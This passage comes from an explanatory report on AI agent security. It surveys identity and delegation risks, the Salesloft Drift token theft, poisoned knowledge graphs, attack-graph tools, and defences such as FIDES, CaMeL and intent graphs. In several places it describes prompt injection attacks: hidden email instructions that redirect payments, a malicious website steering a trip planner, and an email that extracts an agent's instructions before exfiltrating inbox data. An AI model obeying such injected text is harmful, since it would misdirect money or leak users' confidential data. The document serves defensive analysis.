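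Capabilities would protect Ana's company if Ben asked the assistant to open a contract that only Ana may read. They help less when a stranger's email misleads the assistant while it is working for Ana, because she may open contracts and send emails, and the assistant can properly hold capabilities for both. Restricting each permission to a particular task could reduce this risk.

An agent is also easier to exploit than the compiler was. The customer had to misuse a field meant for a file name, but any text an agent reads may influence what it does next.

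### Whose authority does an agent use?

Microsoft's identity service, Entra, gives agents identities of their own. In one arrangement that Microsoft documents, the agent acts on behalf of a signed-in user and can reach only what that user has consented to and may access. If Ben asked such an agent to make a payment, the request would fail because he isn't in Finance. In another, the agent acts under its own authority, so the company has to decide whose requests the agent should accept.

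An Entra agent identity has no credentials of its own. According to Microsoft, a parent record called a blueprint creates the identity and can impersonate it. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) says that the blueprint holds the credentials while the agent identities hold the permissions. An attacker who steals a blueprint's credentials may be able to act as every agent beneath it. If Ana's company ran twenty agents from one blueprint, the attacker could use the permissions of whichever agent had the most access.

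This design lets administrators manage many agents from one place, and the company doesn't have to protect a separate password for each. According to Microsoft, a new agent identity starts with limited permissions, which can include some inherited from its blueprint. An administrator can then assign more access to each agent directly.

An agent can also act with the permissions of the person who built it. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) describes agents made with Microsoft's Copilot Studio that connect to other services using their maker's credentials. Shamir works for SpecterOps too, and the article promotes the company's product.

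Suppose Ana had built the purchasing assistant this way, using her own connection to the payment system, and let everyone in the office use it. Ben's path would be:

Ben may use the assistant → the assistant acts as Ana → Ana belongs to Finance → Finance may make payments

The payment system would treat the request as Ana's, so Ben's lack of permission wouldn't block it. Each setting could still look reasonable to the person who approved it, because Ben is supposed to use the assistant and Ana is supposed to make payments.

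Shamir describes several variations:

- If the maker lets people use the agent without signing in, anyone with the link may be able to use the maker's access.
- Someone who can edit the agent may be able to change its instructions while it keeps working with another person's credentials.
- An agent can start an automated workflow that contains saved connections of its own. That workflow can start another with different connections, and the original user's identity may play no part in the final permission check.
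- Several agents may share one identity with extensive access, so the permissions one agent needs become available to the others.

Shamir describes what particular settings allow, but gives no figures for how many organisations have such paths or how often attackers have used them. Microsoft has introduced controls that let administrators restrict makers' credentials and anonymous access, so a path that works in one company may be closed in another.

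A map of these paths can also be incomplete. Shamir's software, which Kohler says is still in preview, records that an agent acts as someone else only when it can confirm this from the agent's settings. It leaves out some other relationships, including who shares a saved connection, because it can't yet collect them reliably. This avoids false alarms, but a company can't rule out a path just because the map doesn't show it.

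### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers stole data from many organisations by using permissions already granted to Drift, an AI chatbot that businesses put on their websites. Drift's owner, Salesloft, let customers connect it to services such as Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. These connections used OAuth tokens, which let one application use another without the customer's password.

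According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's note to clients, Salesloft confirmed that attackers had accessed its development platform between March and June and stolen the tokens. The attackers used the tokens to take data from customers' Salesforce systems from 8 August until at least 18 August. Google's security researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

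On 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate the old tokens. Salesloft didn't say in the notice that someone had already stolen them (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google's warning followed on 26 August. Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports that the attackers had also targeted tokens for Drift's other integrations, and that Google then advised customers to treat all of those tokens as compromised.

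The attackers used stolen tokens that still carried the access customers had given Drift, so they didn't need a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The data they took could also have given them access to other systems. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers concentrated on secrets such as keys for Amazon's cloud service and the data platform Snowflake.

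The attackers stole Drift's tokens without attacking the model behind its chatbot. Tokens stolen from an ordinary calendar app with the same access would have worked just as well. An agent service that stores its customers' tokens in one place runs a similar risk, even if its model resists every injected instruction.

### When a false fact becomes a permission

A company can use one knowledge graph both to inform its agents and to decide what they may access. Babeanu recommends this approach and calls it knowledge-based access control. A request succeeds only if the graph contains a suitable path and the request meets other conditions, such as limits on the time of day or the user's location.

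A gateway in front of each tool checks every request against fixed rules. The graph includes agents as well as people, so a rule can depend on both the user and the agent acting for them. In one example, an agent that is allowed to use only a particular MCP server tries to call another agent. The graph contains no path for this, so the gateway blocks the call. Because the rules are fixed, an attacker can't gain an exception through persuasion.

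An attacker may be able to gain authority by changing the facts that permission rules depend on. Babeanu's demonstration involves an insurance company whose customers can see information about their own household. If extraction software read a forged document and added a stranger to a household, the stranger could gain access to that household's insurance policies without anyone approving a new permission.

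In the notation used earlier, K is the knowledge graph and P is the permission graph. If π stands for the company's access rules, this design makes

P = π(K)

Any edit to K that changes the result of π therefore also changes permissions, even if the person or program making the edit doesn't know which rules use the edited fact.

This would make the earlier attack on Ana's supplier records easier. In that attack, the attacker had to register Company B, forge a factoring letter and get Company B approved as a payee. Suppose the company replaced the approval with a rule that Finance may pay any company through which a supplier is billed. The forged letter would then both redirect the money and authorise the payment, so the attacker would need only two edits. The payment system would also stop being an independent check, because it would rely on the same false link as the supplier lookup.

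An attacker can sometimes gain access by removing a fact. If a rule stops employees from approving payments to companies they own, deleting an ownership link lifts the ban. Splitting the owner into two nodes could have the same effect, because the rule might check the node that has no link to the company. Small edits to ordinary text caused splits like this in the GraphRAG experiments.

Babeanu's demonstration doesn't test attacks on the graph, so it doesn't show how often a false fact would produce an unwanted permission. The experiments on planted documents don't show this either, because they measured wrong answers rather than wrongly granted access. An attacker might find it harder to satisfy a rule that requires an exact type of link than to mislead a model that answers from loosely related text. But a fixed rule will accept any link that matches, even one that a model might flag as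 odd.

Ana's company could reduce the risk by giving every type of link that affects access the same protection as a permission. Only authorised staff could then add or delete a billing link, and a letter from a supplier would count only as a request for them to do so. The company would lose some of the convenience of automatic updates and would have to review the list of protected links whenever someone changed an access rule.

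## How are multi-step attack paths found before they are used?

An attack graph is a defender's model of how an attacker could chain separate weaknesses to reach a target. Ana's company could use one to look for routes to a wrong payment before an attacker finds them. According to *Thinking in Graphs* (2026), Phillips and Swiler introduced attack graphs for computer networks, and Sheyner and colleagues later generated them automatically. The tool MulVAL then made the method practical for larger networks by treating the search as a problem in logic.

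### From an inventory to an attack graph

The defender starts with an inventory of components (such as agents, tools and databases), the data flows between them, their known weaknesses and everyone's permissions. Each entry becomes a fact, such as "anyone can send mail to Ana's inbox" or "the assistant may call send_payment". The defender then adds rules for what an attacker can do when certain facts hold. Software applies the rules, adds each conclusion as a new fact, and repeats until nothing new appears. If the conclusions include "the attacker can cause a wrong payment", the chain of rules that led to it is a possible attack path.

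Some steps need any one of several conditions. An attacker can corrupt Supplier A's record with either a forged letter or a clerk's stolen password. Other steps need several conditions at once. In the earlier attack, Company B received the money only because the lookup led to its account and Finance also had permission to pay it. If v is a step and u₁ to uₖ are its conditions, the two cases are

any one condition: v = u₁ ∨ u₂ ∨ … ∨ uₖ

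all conditions: v = u₁ ∧ u₂ ∧ … ∧ uₖ

A plain drawing of nodes and links doesn't show this difference, so a reader could mistake one branch of a joint step for a complete attack.

### The assistant's paths to a wrong payment

In the simplest version of Ana's company, the payment system checks only that Ana may make payments, and every step in the graph needs just one condition.

| Link | From | To | How the attacker uses it |
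|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outsider | Supplier records | Extraction software turns a forged letter into a triple |
| 2 | Outsider | Clerk's login | The outsider steals a password |
| 3 | Clerk's login | Supplier records | The clerk may edit any record |
| 4 | Supplier records | Assistant | The lookup returns the wrong account |
| 5 | Outsider | Assistant | Hidden instructions in an email supply another account |
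| 6 | Assistant | Wrong payment | The assistant calls send_payment |

The graph contains three paths to a wrong payment:

- forged letter: 1 → 4 → 6
- stolen password: 2 → 3 → 4 → 6
- email: 5 → 6

A cut is a set of links whose removal blocks every path. The smallest cut here is link 6, but removing it would stop the assistant from paying anyone. If the company has to keep link 6, the smallest cut is links 4 and 5. No other single link would be enough, because the letter path and the email path share only link 6.

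Removing a link means making that step impossible for the attacker, which doesn't require disabling a feature. To remove link 4, the company could phone a supplier before the assistant first uses a new account. To remove link 5, software could reject any account number that didn't come from the supplier records.

When every step needs only one condition, standard algorithms can find the smallest cut quickly, even in very large graphs. The size of this cut always equals the largest number of paths that share no removable link, which the same algorithms also find.

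### Why joint conditions make the smallest cut hard to find

Joint conditions can help the defender. If the payment system also requires Finance to have permission to pay the recipient, strict approval of new payees blocks all three paths, unless the attacker already controls an approved payee. But in a large graph, joint conditions can make the smallest set of fixes much harder to find.

Suppose two people have to approve each new payee, and only certain pairs of employees may do this. An attacker needs to control both accounts in one of those pairs. The company wants to protect as few accounts as possible with hardware security keys, while still protecting at least one account in every pair.

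If any two of a company's three employees can approve a payee, there are three possible attacks, one for each pair. Any two of these attacks share an employee, so the largest number of separate attacks is one. But protecting one account isn't enough, because the other two employees still form a pair. The company has to protect two accounts, so the rule that made plain graphs easy no longer holds.

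This problem is known as vertex cover, and it is NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly, and most researchers doubt that one exists. Since an attack graph with joint conditions can represent any vertex cover problem, finding the smallest set of fixes for such a graph is at least as hard.

Testing a proposed fix is still easy. The defender deletes the facts it would block, runs the rules again and checks whether the wrong payment still follows. With 15 possible fixes, a computer could test all 32,768 combinations.

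### ATAG

Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, extended MulVAL to applications made of several agents. A MulVAL rule has the form

L₀ :- L₁, …, Lₙ

which means that L₀ is true if all of L₁ to Lₙ are true. Two rules with the same L₀ represent alternative ways to reach it, so MulVAL can handle both kinds of step.

ATAG adds facts about which agents take input from users, which agents pass data to each other, which can reach the internet, and which model each one runs on. Under one of its rules, an agent is open to prompt injection if it takes user input, runs on a model with a known prompt injection weakness, and has no input filter. Other rules describe how the attack can spread from that agent to the next.

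The known weaknesses come from a database that Gandhi and colleagues built because no standard one existed for language models. Its 44 records came from three papers and the researchers' own attacks, and covered 37 model versions. Each record is for one version, so at least 30 versions have only one record.

ATAG was tested on two applications running on GPT-4o-mini. The first is a trip planner with three agents that run in sequence. An attacker adds a recommendation for a malicious website to a travel request, the research agent reads the site, and the final itinerary sends the traveller to a dangerous place. ATAG represents this attack as a chain of three weaknesses. The second application has five agents that sort and answer email. The attacker's first email gets the application to reveal one agent's instructions. A second email makes it search the inbox for confidential messages and send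 back their subjects, senders and opening characters.

ATAG's graphs contained both attacks, which Gandhi and colleagues treat as validation. But they had written the rules for these scenarios, so the tests show that MulVAL can represent such attacks, not that it would discover one its users hadn't thought of. The researchers didn't count false alarms, and they leave larger applications and choosing fixes automatically to future work.

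A joint condition can give false assurance. Under one rule in ATAG, the email application can leak private messages only if it can also leak its instructions. If a defender prevented the instruction leak, the attack on private messages would also disappear from the graph, but an attacker could probably skip the email that extracts the instructions and guess them instead.

Writing rules by hand is slow. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) uses language models to write MulVAL rules for web security. The resulting graphs go to an agent that carries out authorised test attacks. A wrong rule can hide a real path or add a false one, so someone still has to check the model's rules.

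### The causal threat graph and its measures

*SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes a causal threat graph. Its nodes are stages of an agent's work, such as retrieving a document or calling a tool, and its links show how a problem at one stage causes a problem at the next. Each link is labelled with the attacker's technique and what that technique requires, and the graph marks where a defence could interrupt the path. The graph mainly helps people trace an attack from an untrusted input to its effect, whereas ATAG derives its paths from rules.

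The causal threat graph can't contain cycles, but an agent can write a false fact to memory, read it a week later and write it again in a summary. To include this loop, the defender would have to draw the memory separately for each point in time.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose several measures for tracking an agent's security. Privilege Escalation Distance is the length of the shortest path from any untrusted input to any privileged action:

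PED = min dist(u, π), over all untrusted inputs u and privileged actions π

In the purchasing assistant's graph, the distance is two, because the email path has two links. Cutting link 5 raises the distance to three, and cutting link 4 as well leaves no path.

They read a higher distance as more barriers for the attacker, but a link isn't always much of a barrier. Stealing a well-guarded password and sending an email both count as one step. The measure also covers only the shortest path, so the company could block both routes through the supplier records without changing the distance. Because it follows one chain of links, it doesn't count the other conditions that a joint step needs.

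Unsafe Action Rate measures behaviour instead. It is the share of test scenarios in which the agent breaks a policy:

UAR = scenarios with a violation ÷ all scenarios

The scenarios can include harmless requests as well as attacks, so the mix affects the result. An agent that fails on 20 of 100 attacks has a failure rate of 20%. Adding 100 harmless requests that it handles correctly lowers the rate to 10%, although the agent is no safer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend reporting results separately for each type of attack, which avoids much of this problem.

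### AgentFence, a test across agent designs

*Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agent designs against 14 types of attack to find out how much the design itself matters. Every agent used the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and worked on 91 questions from HotpotQA. The agents had to plan, find sources, answer and deal with follow-up questions. The researchers introduced the attacks gradually during these conversations, through channels such as web content, tool results and shared memory.

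A run counted as a security break when the agent misused a tool, acted on the wrong person's authority, or accepted a corrupted goal or memory. A wrong answer counted only if the record of the run connected it to the attack.

| Design | Average break rate |
|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 51% |
| CrewAI | 48% |
| BabyAGI | 45% |
| OpenDevin | 42% |
| Deep-Researcher | 39% |
| Open-Researcher | 36% |
| LlamaIndex | 34% |
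| LangGraph | 29% |

Attacks that ran up the victim's bills had the highest reported average success rate, at 62%, followed by attacks that confused the agent about authority (54%) and poisoned retrieval (47%). The success rate of delegation attacks rose from 18% to 46% under looser settings. In tests on two of the agents, turning off lasting memory reduced successful attacks through poisoned retrieval and manipulated plans by up to 35%. This is consistent with memory being a link in these attacks, though it clearly isn't the only route.

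Some of the results contradict each other. The text puts direct prompt injection below 20%, but a table marks all eight designs as breaking in at least 30% of runs. The same table marks only CrewAI as reaching 30% for confusion about authority. If the average covers all eight designs, it can't be higher than

(100% + 7 × 30%) ÷ 8 ≈ 39%

which is well below the reported 54%. Puppala and colleagues repeat these figures in the version published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The order of the designs may still be right, since the researchers say it stayed stable when they changed the 30% threshold, but the rates for individual attacks need an independent check.

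The comparison's main results also come from a single, fairly old model. A limited repeat with another model gave different rates but a similar ranking.

### What the standard lists cover

Security teams often start from a published list of threats. OWASP (2025), the web security organisation, released its first Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December. Several entries cover attacks on graphs. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025), these include poisoned memory and retrieval, compromised tools, and agents that misuse inherited access. Another entry, Cascading Failures, covers errors that spread from one agent to others. These categories help a team decide what to look for, but it still has to work out which weaknesses connect in its own system.

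MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Dehghantanha and Homayoun matched their categories to the ATLAS matrix, which they cite as of 2026. They found techniques for poisoning knowledge bases and agent memory, and for misusing tools, but no direct match for an attack that spreads from agent to agent. They also compared their categories with OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications. That list has no separate category for agent memory or communication between agents, but OWASP's newer list for agents has both.

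*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, September 2026) has the most detailed of these classifications. It reviews 66 studies and identifies 32 families of threats. It labels each family by the part of the system it affects, the boundary it crosses, the security property it violates and the agent designs in which researchers have tested it. One family is cross-tool exploitation, where legitimate tools combine to do something that no single operation would be allowed to do.

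Baek and colleagues say that their labels don't record the order of events or what caused what. The three edits to Ana's supplier records would therefore get the same labels in any order, although the attack works only if Company B registers first. An attack graph can include that requirement. In their review, Baek and colleagues also found that testing was uneven. Of the 22 experimental studies they examined in detail, 16 used a single agent.

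### Why a path can be missing or false

An attack graph can't include a component that nobody listed. TechRepublic reports that many organisations had already deployed agents without their IT and security teams. Even small mistakes in an inventory can hide an attack. The facts printed in the ATAG paper call one agent both "travelResearch" and "travelRsrch", probably to save space. MulVAL would treat these as two different agents, so the trip planner attack would not appear in the graph.

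Weaknesses missing from the database have the same effect. The trip planner attack relies on three records for GPT-4o-mini. The analysis couldn't find that chain in an application running entirely on one of the models with a single record, however vulnerable the application was. If a company upgraded to a model missing from the database, all its attack paths might immediately disappear from the results.

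Tools and connections also change while agents run. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a graph that grows with each tool call and each message between agents. In its example, a text message tells one agent to ask another to uninstall an app. The second agent enters the graph only when the first contacts it. This graph is more up to date than an inventory, but it records a path only after an attack has started to use it. Ana's company would need both, and would have to rebuild the attack graph whenever it added a tool or changed a permission.

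Models add a further uncertainty, because the same attack may fail in one run and work in the next. If an attack works 5% of the time and the runs are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

ATAG estimates the risk of a path by multiplying the scores along it. If a path has three steps that each work 60% of the time, its estimated chance of success is about 22%. This assumes the steps succeed or fail independently. If the agents all run on the same model, text that fools one may fool the others too, and the true chance could be as high as 60%.

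Attack graphs can also contain many paths that wouldn't work. In the earlier census of MCP tools, practical tests confirmed the risk in fewer than a fifth of the tools that looked risky from their descriptions. Baek and colleagues warn that too many alerts can overwhelm the people or software monitoring an agent. Leaving out every uncertain link would shorten the list of paths but could hide a real attack.

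Ana's company could try each path on a copy of its system, with a test account in place of Account 2. If the attack worked, that would show the path needs fixing. A failed attempt would be weaker evidence that the path is safe, because the model might behave differently on the next attempt or after an upgrade.

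## How can a system limit the harm when its inputs are corrupted?

No search finds every attack path, so Ana's company also needs defences that still work once a hidden instruction or a false fact has reached the assistant. Telling the model to be careful had no effect in the Oracle Poisoning tests. Instead, the company can put ordinary software between the model and its tools to refuse any call that breaks a fixed rule, regardless of what led the model to make it.

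### Labels for trust and secrecy

Information-flow control is one way to write such rules. Software labels each piece of data, carries the labels along when the agent combines data, and restricts the agent's actions based on the resulting labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, FIDES.

A label has two parts. One is trust, which in the simplest version is either trusted or untrusted. The other is secrecy, which can be the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two items x and y, the labels combine too:

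trust(x, y) = trusted only if x and y are both trusted

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose Ana, the legal team and Supplier A may all read the contract, but only Ana and Supplier A may read the invoice. An email that draws on both documents may go to Ana or Supplier A, but not to the legal team.

Costa and colleagues use two basic rules to block actions. A tool call with real consequences may run only if the call and its arguments come from trusted data. A call that sends data out may run only if every recipient is permitted to read that data.

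Either rule would stop a stranger's email from getting the assistant to send out the contract. The stranger's text influenced the call, and the stranger isn't one of the contract's readers. It doesn't matter whether the assistant opened the email or the contract first, because labels combine the same way in either order.

### The invoice payment, with labels

A simple agent keeps everything it has read in one context, with one trust label. Ana's request is trusted, but the invoice comes from outside, so reading it makes the whole context untrusted. The software then blocks send_payment, even if the invoice is genuine.

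FIDES limits the harm from corrupted inputs by hiding data from the model. When a tool returns something less trusted than the context, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also send a question about the variable to a second, quarantined model that has no tools, and the software can restrict the answer to a fixed form such as yes or no.

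Ana's payment could then go like this:

| Step | What the planning model sees | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ana asks the assistant to pay Supplier A's invoice | The request | Trusted |
| read_inbox | The name of a variable that holds the invoice | Invoice untrusted |
| look_up_supplier, using the name in Ana's request | Account 1 | Trusted |
| read_contract | The agreed price | Trusted |
| Quarantined model compares the invoice with the price | "Yes" | Untrusted, but only one bit |
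| send_payment | Account 1 and the agreed price | Both trusted |
| send_email to Ana | The payment reference | Trusted |

The payment rule needs an exception for the yes-or-no answer. This weakens the rule, since a forged invoice could turn a "no" into a "yes" and trigger a payment that isn't due. But it couldn't change the account or the amount.

The source of the supplier's name also matters, because under FIDES's rules a tool's result inherits the labels of its arguments. In the original version of this payment, the assistant took the name from the untrusted invoice, so the account number returned by the tool would also be labelled untrusted and the software would block the payment.

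### What FIDES guarantees, and what it costs

Costa and colleagues prove that their label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which rules out direct flows of secret data to places an outsider can see. Explicit secrecy doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choices. If the assistant emails Supplier A only when a contract is about to lapse, an outsider who sees the email can infer the contract's status. A stronger property, noninterference, would cover such cases, but the researchers consider it too restrictive for practical agents.

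The design also takes tool descriptions as trusted, so it offers no guarantee against the poisoned descriptions that a malicious tool provider can write.

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. With GPT-4o, 152 prompt injections succeeded against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES with its blocking rules switched off, and none with the rules on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes with the rules on, but the researchers rejected these after inspecting them.

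That zero depends on good labels. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A company labelling its own data wouldn't know in advance which fields attacks would use.

The cost shows up in the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Environment | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
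| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

The paper's main result is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than the basic agent when both must follow the security rules. Averaged over the four environments, FIDES completed 50% of tasks, about two-fifths fewer than the 84% the basic agent completed without rules. A stronger reasoning model, o1, used the variables better and doubled FIDES's lead over the restricted basic agent to 16 points.

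Some of the lost tasks were ones the rules were meant to block. Many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what an attacker would want it to do. But even a careful accounts clerk does something similar every day, and a company can't stop doing that work.

In one of the successes, the task told the agent to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions, so the agent saw a large amount, decided it was suspicious and changed the password. This broke no rule, because the agent had used only trusted data. Labels restrict which data can affect an action, but they don't prevent bad decisions based on trusted data.

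### CaMeL and its 2026 successors

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) makes the agent commit to a plan before it reads anything untrusted. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A separate interpreter runs the program and calls the tools, while a quarantined model without tools extracts values from untrusted text. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and runs a policy check before every tool call.

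Injected text can reach only the quarantined model, so it can't add a step to the program. It can still change a value, such as an email address, and the policy checks are meant to catch such changes.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formalizes what a trust check guarantees. If a value passes the check, no change to the untrusted data could have altered it. In the paper's example, the policy tests an email's subject and body but not the recipient's address, which came from an untrusted message. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover where the email goes.

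*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's prompt injections with comparable task performance. However, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python features such as exceptions and dynamic typing prevent the implementation from providing strong guarantees about information flow, and it recommends a simpler language built for security.

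CaMeL's policies look at one call at a time, which leaves them open to the weakness of any local check. CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a finite set of states and tests them against rules about every possible path. One of its rules for payments is

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path", and a tainted value is one that untrusted data has influenced. Other rules can set the order of steps, so Ana's company could require the assistant to confirm an account before paying it. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the path that breaks it, and the model can try to repair the plan. The method treats a loop as if it could run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects safe plans.

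CaMeLoT examines the agent's steps but not the history of the data those steps use. In the attack on Ana's supplier records, the attacker finished all three edits before the assistant made a plan, and the plan itself was ordinary.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents that call one another. Untrusted data still can't add a step anywhere in the system, but it can select among steps already in the plan, which the paper calls branch steering. If the plan is to pay an invoice when it matches the contract and otherwise email Ana, an invoice forged to match the contract can trigger the payment.

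### Permission for the present task

Another approach ignores where data came from and limits the agent to the calls its current task needs. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, has a language model write these limits down as an intent graph:

G = (V, E, Λ, Π, R)

V is a set of goals, and E records which goals must come before others. Λ lists the tools allowed for each goal, Π holds rules about their arguments (the scope), and R marks goals the agent may repeat. The model builds the graph from the user's request and the list of available tools, before the agent reads any outside content. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against the graph in a few millionths of a second.

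If Ana asks the assistant to pay Supplier A's invoice and send her a confirmation, the graph might be:

| Goal | Allowed tool | What must come first | Scope rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the invoice | read_inbox | Nothing | None |
| Find the account | look_up_supplier | Nothing | The supplier is Supplier A |
| Check the price | read_contract | Find the invoice | The contract is with Supplier A |
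| Pay | send_payment | The three goals above | None |
| Confirm | send_email | Pay | The recipient is Ana |

The assistant can't email the contract to a stranger because the only permitted recipient is Ana. But no scope rule restricts the payment's account, because Ana's request doesn't contain an account number. This gap was common in Shavit's tests, where 61% of goals left the arguments unrestricted.

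Shavit replayed logged AgentDojo runs of an agent based on GPT-4o and counted an attack as stopped if the audit flagged its first malicious call. The table gives results for 76 tasks that he hadn't used to design the system.

| What the audit checked | Attack success | Legitimate tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | – |
| Allowed tools | 10.2% | 16% |
| Allowed tools and scope | 5.5% | 33% |
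| Allowed tools, scope and order | 3.3% | 40% |

The plain list of tools provides most of the protection. Each further check stops fewer attacks and interrupts more legitimate work, and checking the order provides the least security relative to the disruption it causes.

Many false alarms came from harmless lookups, so Shavit also tried letting the agent read the user's own data without a check. He kept the check on fetching web pages, because a web address can carry data out, as it did in EchoLeak. With this change, the tool and scope checks blocked 8.8% of legitimate tasks and flagged about a quarter, while 4.3% of attacks still reached a harmful step. A reasoning model that reviewed the remaining flags without seeing any tool output cleared about a quarter of the false alarms and none of the harmful calls.

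These numbers need caution because a replay can't show whether the agent would have found another route after a block. AgentDojo's own tool filter, in which a model picks the relevant tools before the agent starts, held successful attacks to 6.5% in live runs without reducing the number of tasks completed. When Shavit ran a newer agent based on GPT-5.2 with no defence, it followed the injected instructions in none of 20 runs, so there was nothing for the audit to prevent.

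Shavit didn't test attackers who adapt to the audit. Such an attacker would probably stop asking for forbidden tools and try to change the arguments of permitted ones. Ana's payment would be an obvious target. The audit also relies on an accurate tool list, so a poisoned description could put an unneeded tool into the graph before the task begins.

### Delegation on top of existing permissions

An intent graph limits the task but doesn't establish whose authority the agent has. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, add that to relationship-based systems like Zanzibar without rewriting a company's existing permissions. For each right r, the new rule is

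allowed(r) = original holders of r ∪ (agents in scope ∩ agents acting for a holder of r)

An agent is in scope if it has an active session in the part of the organisation that the resource belongs to. It acts for someone if a chain of delegations leads from that person to the agent, possibly through other agents. Each delegation can have conditions, such as an expiry time. For example, Ana might delegate to her assistant for one hour, and the assistant could pass that authority on to a payment agent. When the hour ends, the assistant loses the authority Ana delegated, and so does the payment agent.

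Ibrahim and Li prove that the system lets an agent use a right only if a human holds that right, a valid chain connects that human to the agent, and the agent has a session in scope. They also prove that the new rules do not change human permissions.

The word "some" matters because the theorem can hold even when one person uses another's authority. Suppose Ana and Ben have both delegated to the same assistant, and Ben asks it for a payment. The published rules check only the assistant and the payment system, so Ana's delegation is enough to satisfy them. Ben has then used Ana's authority, much as the customer used the compiler's in Hardy's story. Giving each person's assistant a separate identity would avoid this.

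The system is fast enough to use. In a synthetic test with about 786,000 stored relations, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds, although slow cases roughly doubled the mean. The tests measured speed and included no attacks.

### What the AIOracle game proves

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) borrows a method from cryptography, where researchers define security as a game that an attacker tries to win. An AIOracle, in the paper's terms, is any AI system that learns a model and then uses it to respond to prompts. The attacker gets stated powers, such as choosing part of the context, and tries to make the system produce a result that violates a condition φ. That condition can have separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness:

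φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂

The paper proves that splitting the problem this way is sound. In its main design, a "creative" AIOracle writes code, and a "boring" one must verify that the code obeys a written constitution before it runs. This works only if the code has enough structure and documentation to be verified.

The designer chooses φ, and the paper states that no algorithm can define a correct or useful answer. The proof does not help if φ relies on a corrupted supplier graph.

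### Three attackers against each defence

Nobody has tested all these defences against the same attackers, so the table shows what follows from their designs. It covers three attackers: a stranger who hides instructions in an email, a thief who uses a clerk's password to replace Account 1 with Account 2 in the supplier records, and someone who gets a false permission approved.

| Defence | Injected instructions | False account in trusted records | False permission |
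|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Blocks calls that break a label rule | Pays Account 2 | Lets data out if the attacker is now a permitted reader |
| CaMeL and CaMeLoT | Stop new steps, and bad values if a policy tests them | Pay Account 2 | Same weakness as FIDES |
| Intent graph | Blocks tools and arguments outside the task | Pays Account 2 | Doesn't check permissions |
| Delegation overlay | Limits the agent to delegated authority, which it may still misuse | Pays Account 2 | Accepts the permission |
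| AIOracle verification | Blocks code that breaks a written rule | Pays Account 2 if the rule relies on those records | Accepts it if the rule relies on permissions |

The middle column is uniform because each of these designs has to trust some data without checking it. FIDES labels the lookup's result as trusted because the company trusts its supplier records. The label is correct, but like a signature, it shows only where the account number came from, not whether Supplier A owns the account.

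Finer labels help against some false facts. Costa and colleagues also describe trust labels that list everyone who could have written the data, and these lists combine by union:

writers(x, y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

The forged factoring letter, for example, created a billing link from Supplier A to Company B. If the extraction software carried the letter's label into the graph, the link's list of writers would include whoever sent the letter. Any account number reached through the link would inherit that list. A rule that only the records team may determine where money goes would then block the payment until someone on the team had checked the letter.

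The thief with the clerk's password would still get through, because the list of writers would contain only the records team. Catching that edit requires evidence from outside the graph, such as a phone call to Supplier A.

### When the enforcer reads a corrupted graph

The right-hand column has a similar cause. An enforcer makes its decision by applying a check to the permission graph P:

decision = check(request, P)

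If an attacker changes P to P′, the same correct code returns check(request, P′). In the earlier attack on Ana's company, the third edit gave Finance permission to pay Company B. Ibrahim and Li's theorem would hold for that payment because Ana has the right to make it, she has delegated that right to the assistant, and the assistant's session is in scope. The overlay preserves human permissions exactly, including mistaken ones.

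The overlay also gives attackers a new target, the relations writer. This component records delegations and sessions as they begin and end, and Ibrahim and Li assume it is secure. In their speed tests, a typical update adds three links: one from a person to an agent, one from the agent to a session, and one from the session to a scope. An attacker who could make the relations writer add three such links of their choice could give their own agent access through Ana.

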